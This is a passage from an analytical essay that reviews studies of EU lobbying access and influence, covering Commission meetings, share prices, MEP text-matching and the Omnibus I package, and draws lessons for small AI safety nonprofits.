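Logeart linked the comments to 39,098 meetings with Commissioners, their cabinets and Directors-General. Counting each organisation at a joint meeting separately raised the total by 15 percent, to 45,047. Logeart counted an organisation as having access if it had at least one meeting before the Commission adopted the regulation.

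Organisations with access also wrote longer comments and were more often from the EU, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. Logeart therefore estimated how likely each commenter was to have access, given its type and origin and the length, language and complexity of its comment. She then paired comments from organisations with access with comments from organisations that were about as likely to have it but did not. In the resulting sample of 3,802 comments, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these traits.

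In this sample, access raised the odds of success by 29 percent on both measures. A second matching method, which kept more of the comments, found increases of 25 percent for shared wording and 22 percent for GPT-4's judgements, though the latter narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These effects are modest, since a 29 percent increase in the odds would raise a 13 percent chance of success to about 16 percent.

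The benefit depended on whom an organisation had met. Access to the Commission's President, Vice-Presidents or foreign policy chief raised the odds by 63 percent, and access to a Director-General raised them by 52 percent. Access to cabinet members raised them by 26 percent, but this effect disappeared when Logeart accounted for the other kinds of access. All six of The Future Society's meetings were with cabinet members.

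The number of meetings mattered too.

| Meetings before the regulation's adoption | Change in odds of success | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1% | No |
| 4–8 | +17% | No |
| 9–26 | +52% | Yes |
| 27–311 | +49% | Yes |

The Centre for the Governance of AI, with one listed meeting, would be in the first row, and The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute would be in the second. The estimates for these rows are very imprecise, so they don't prove that the groups' meetings were useless. For four to eight meetings, the data are consistent with anything from an 18 percent fall in the odds to a 67 percent rise.

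### Connections or information?

Logeart also tried to find out why access helps. An organisation might give officials useful information, build a personal connection with them, learn how the Commission works, or simply be good at its job. To separate these explanations, she used the change of Commission in December 2019, when some officials left and others stayed. An organisation gets little from its connection with an official who has left, but it keeps what it learned about how the Commission works.

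She looked at 4,414 comments from the new Commission's term. Past meetings with officials who had stayed raised the odds of success by 60 percent. Past meetings with officials who had left had no significant effect, and neither did meetings held after the Commission had adopted the regulation. The later meetings serve as a check because they can't have affected the text. If good organisations simply had more meetings and more success, later meetings should have predicted success too.

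Logeart concludes that connections matter more than information, but calls the evidence suggestive. One result does not fit her explanation well. Organisations that had met the current Commission more than three months before the draft should also have had connections, yet their odds were only about 11 percent higher, which was not significant. Officials who stay through a change of Commission may differ from the rest, for example by handling the same subject for many years and valuing lobbyists who know its history.

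Her main result has weaknesses too. The meetings could be about any subject, so a company that had discussed farm subsidies would count as having access when it commented on chemicals. The matching also can't remove the problem in the invented example, because it uses traits of the organisation and its comment, but not officials' private opinions. A slight preference for meeting like-minded groups would be enough to produce a similar result. If the officials in the example had met 57 of the groups they agreed with and 43 of the others, meetings would have seemed to raise the odds of success by 26 percent, close to what Logeart found.

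Her use of drafts makes this less likely, since officials could have put the changes they liked into the draft from the start. But it means that the study misses any influence before the draft appeared, and organisations with very good access may not have needed to submit a comment.

### Share prices and merger decisions

Biguri and Stahl used share prices to measure the results of 1,410 meetings between Commissioners and listed companies from November 2014 to November 2019. Of these, 447 were with 71 American companies and 963 were with 202 EU companies. Google had the most meetings, with 55. For each meeting, they calculated the company's abnormal return, which is the part of a share-price change that general market movements don't explain.

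American companies gained almost 0.7 percent in value in the days around a meeting, and the gain lasted for at least the next month. For a company worth €100 billion, that would be nearly €700 million. EU companies gained around 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

The timing raises doubt about whether the meetings caused the American companies' shares to rise. The shares rose within a few days, but Commissioners had two weeks to publish a meeting. Investors may have heard about some meetings from the companies or the press. Companies may also ask to see a Commissioner when something important is happening to their business, and that event could move the share price.

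In their second test, Biguri and Stahl looked at actual Commission decisions on mergers. The Commission has to approve large mergers, and it can demand conditions, such as the sale of part of the business. The test compared mergers by companies that had met a Commissioner with similar mergers by companies that had not. American buyers with meetings were around 30 percent more likely to get approval without conditions. Meetings made no significant difference for EU buyers.

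One proposed explanation is that foreign companies gain more because they face more uncertainty, and perhaps discrimination, from regulators abroad. A conversation with a Commissioner can reduce both. This is plausible, and EU companies may need such meetings less because they can ask their own governments for help. But American companies with good contacts in Brussels may also have prepared their merger cases better, or avoided proposing mergers likely to run into trouble.

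### Matching MEPs with lobbies by their words

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, looked for links between interest groups and MEPs without using meeting logs. They collected position papers from the websites of 2,558 trade associations, professional associations, unions and NGOs, and compared them with 51,432 speeches and about 89,000 amendments by MEPs from the 2014–2019 term. Language models summarised most of these texts, and software scored how similar the papers were in meaning to the speeches and amendments. A further step removed pairs on the same subject with opposing positions, such as a speech for a data-transfer agreement and a paper against it.

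The researchers had no list of true connections between MEPs and lobbies, so they checked their scores against two substitutes. The first was 8,754 pairs of an MEP and a lobby in which one had shared the other's posts on Twitter. The second was 1,365 pairs that had met, according to Integrity Watch EU.

They report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen pair that met a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The researchers' preferred method scored 0.77 on the meetings.

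Most of this score could reflect how active the MEPs and lobbies were, since busy MEPs and busy lobbies tend to meet each other. A crude method that ignored what the texts said, and only multiplied the number of a lobby's position papers by the number of an MEP's amendments, scored 0.72. Using the content of the texts added only about 0.05.

The speeches and amendments date from the term that ended in 2019, but the recorded meetings date from the next one, because Parliament had only just begun to require some MEPs to publish them. The recorded meetings therefore can't have caused the earlier speeches and amendments. MEPs probably met organisations they already agreed with, or had been meeting them for years without publishing it. Suresh and colleagues state that a link between an MEP and a lobby does not prove influence.

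The links also followed political lines. Environmental and social groups matched best with left-leaning MEPs, and technology associations with right-leaning ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a similar split in who met whom on AI. If MEPs mostly meet their allies, lobbyists may use many meetings to supply arguments and wording to MEPs who already agree with them. That can still affect a law, since a good amendment makes an ally more useful, but comparing MEPs' positions before and after the meeting would show no change.

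### The Omnibus I study

In October 2026, Transparency International EU published *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study that combined meeting logs with lobbying positions and the text of Omnibus I, a package that weakened two EU laws on sustainability. One law makes companies report on their environmental and social impact, and the other makes them deal with harm in their supply chains. The final text, adopted in February 2026, applied to fewer companies and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

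The Commission skipped its usual public consultation and instead held a closed roundtable on 6 February 2025, 20 days before it presented the proposal. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the participant list represented business, and 13 called themselves NGOs. Twelve were not in the Transparency Register. The Commission did not publish the list and had no duty to, because requests for expertise are exempt. Transparency International EU obtained it through a document request 17 months after the event.

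The logs showed a similar imbalance. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge, disclosed 12 meetings with lobbyists between taking office on 1 December 2024 and presenting the proposal, eight of them about simplifying EU law. According to *Pod vlivem korporací* (Kotecký, 2026), a Czech news report on the study, companies had 82 percent of Dombrovskis's meetings and 73 percent of those held by Jörgen Warborn, the MEP who led Parliament's work on the package. Small and medium-sized businesses had less than 4 percent of the two men's meetings, although politicians had presented the package largely as a way to help such businesses. That share may be slightly too low, because some trade associations also represent small firms.

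The study concludes that the final law closely reflects what a narrow set of industry voices had asked for. It also reports that ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the supply-chain law had been "modified because of our advocacy".

This is much better evidence than a count of meetings. The meetings, demands and results are consistent with each other and with the company's own account. But ExxonMobil had reasons to take credit, and it had other ways to get the same result. Kotecký reports that the company had urged President Trump to press the EU over these rules in trade talks, and no Brussels log would include that.

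The meetings in the study also can't explain the decision to make cuts, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's President, first mentioned the package in November 2024, before the study's Commission data begins. They may have shaped how far the cuts went. The percentages for Dombrovskis and Warborn include meetings up to October 2026, months after the law was finished. For the Commission's proposal, the relevant evidence is the 12 early meetings and the roundtable.

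Kergueno and colleagues write of "policy capture risks", meaning the danger that officials serve only certain interests. In the press release, *By invitation only*, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) more bluntly accused the Commission of "deference to US and select business interests". The study's wording fits the evidence better.

The Commission rejected the criticism, according to *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026), a report on the German news site n-tv. It had already defended the process the year before, when its representatives told the European Ombudsman that its guidelines allow it to skip an impact assessment when a matter is urgent. They cited the EU's difficult economic situation and a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. In July 2025, a spokesperson said the Commission had moved "quickly to avoid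 unnecessary delays and additional costs" because some of the rules were about to take effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification on drafting of first omnibus*.

Urgency could explain why the Commission held no public consultation, but not why so few of the 110 organisations it listed for the roundtable were NGOs, since inviting more would have taken no longer. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling of the package. The Draghi report is a stronger argument against the claim that lobbying influenced the Commission. If officials already believed that regulation was hurting European companies, they may have wanted to weaken these laws and also preferred to hear from people who agreed, as in the invented example.

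### What applies to small nonprofits

Logeart's study is the most relevant to AI safety groups, because it includes 1,141 comments from NGOs and covers the kind of technical rule to which specialists can contribute. But her main estimate pools NGOs with companies and trade associations, so the effect for NGOs alone could be larger or smaller. Her results also apply better to detailed rules that the Commission adopts alone than to the AI Act itself, which went through Parliament and the Council, where a sound technical argument can still fail in political negotiation.

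If her findings on seniority and staff turnover hold up, a small group that can manage only a few meetings a year may do better meeting a Director-General, or an official likely to stay for a decade, than cabinet members who leave when their Commissioner does. The Future Society met Werner Stengg four times, the sort of repeated contact that builds a connection, but he worked in a cabinet. The study does not cover heads of unit, whom a small group can probably reach more easily.

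The share-price results don't apply to nonprofits, which have no shares. The American companies' gains also don't show that a Boston nonprofit gets more from a meeting than a Brussels one. Biguri and Stahl's explanation depends on how regulators treat foreign companies, for instance when they buy other companies, and AI safety groups don't seek merger approvals.

The text-matching method would suit AI safety groups quite well, because it works only on English papers and they publish many of them. A researcher could compare a group's recommendations with amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI, then check whether the MEPs who wrote matching amendments had met the group before or after writing them. The order of events would be informative even if there were few meetings.

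The three AI safety groups with known figures had 14 Commission meetings between them, and statistical methods are much less useful with so few cases. To detect a rise from 13 to 16 percent reliably, a study would need roughly 2,000 comments from organisations with access and as many from organisations without it. Tracing individual clauses through successive drafts is slow, but for groups this small it is the only one of these methods that could show whether a particular meeting mattered.
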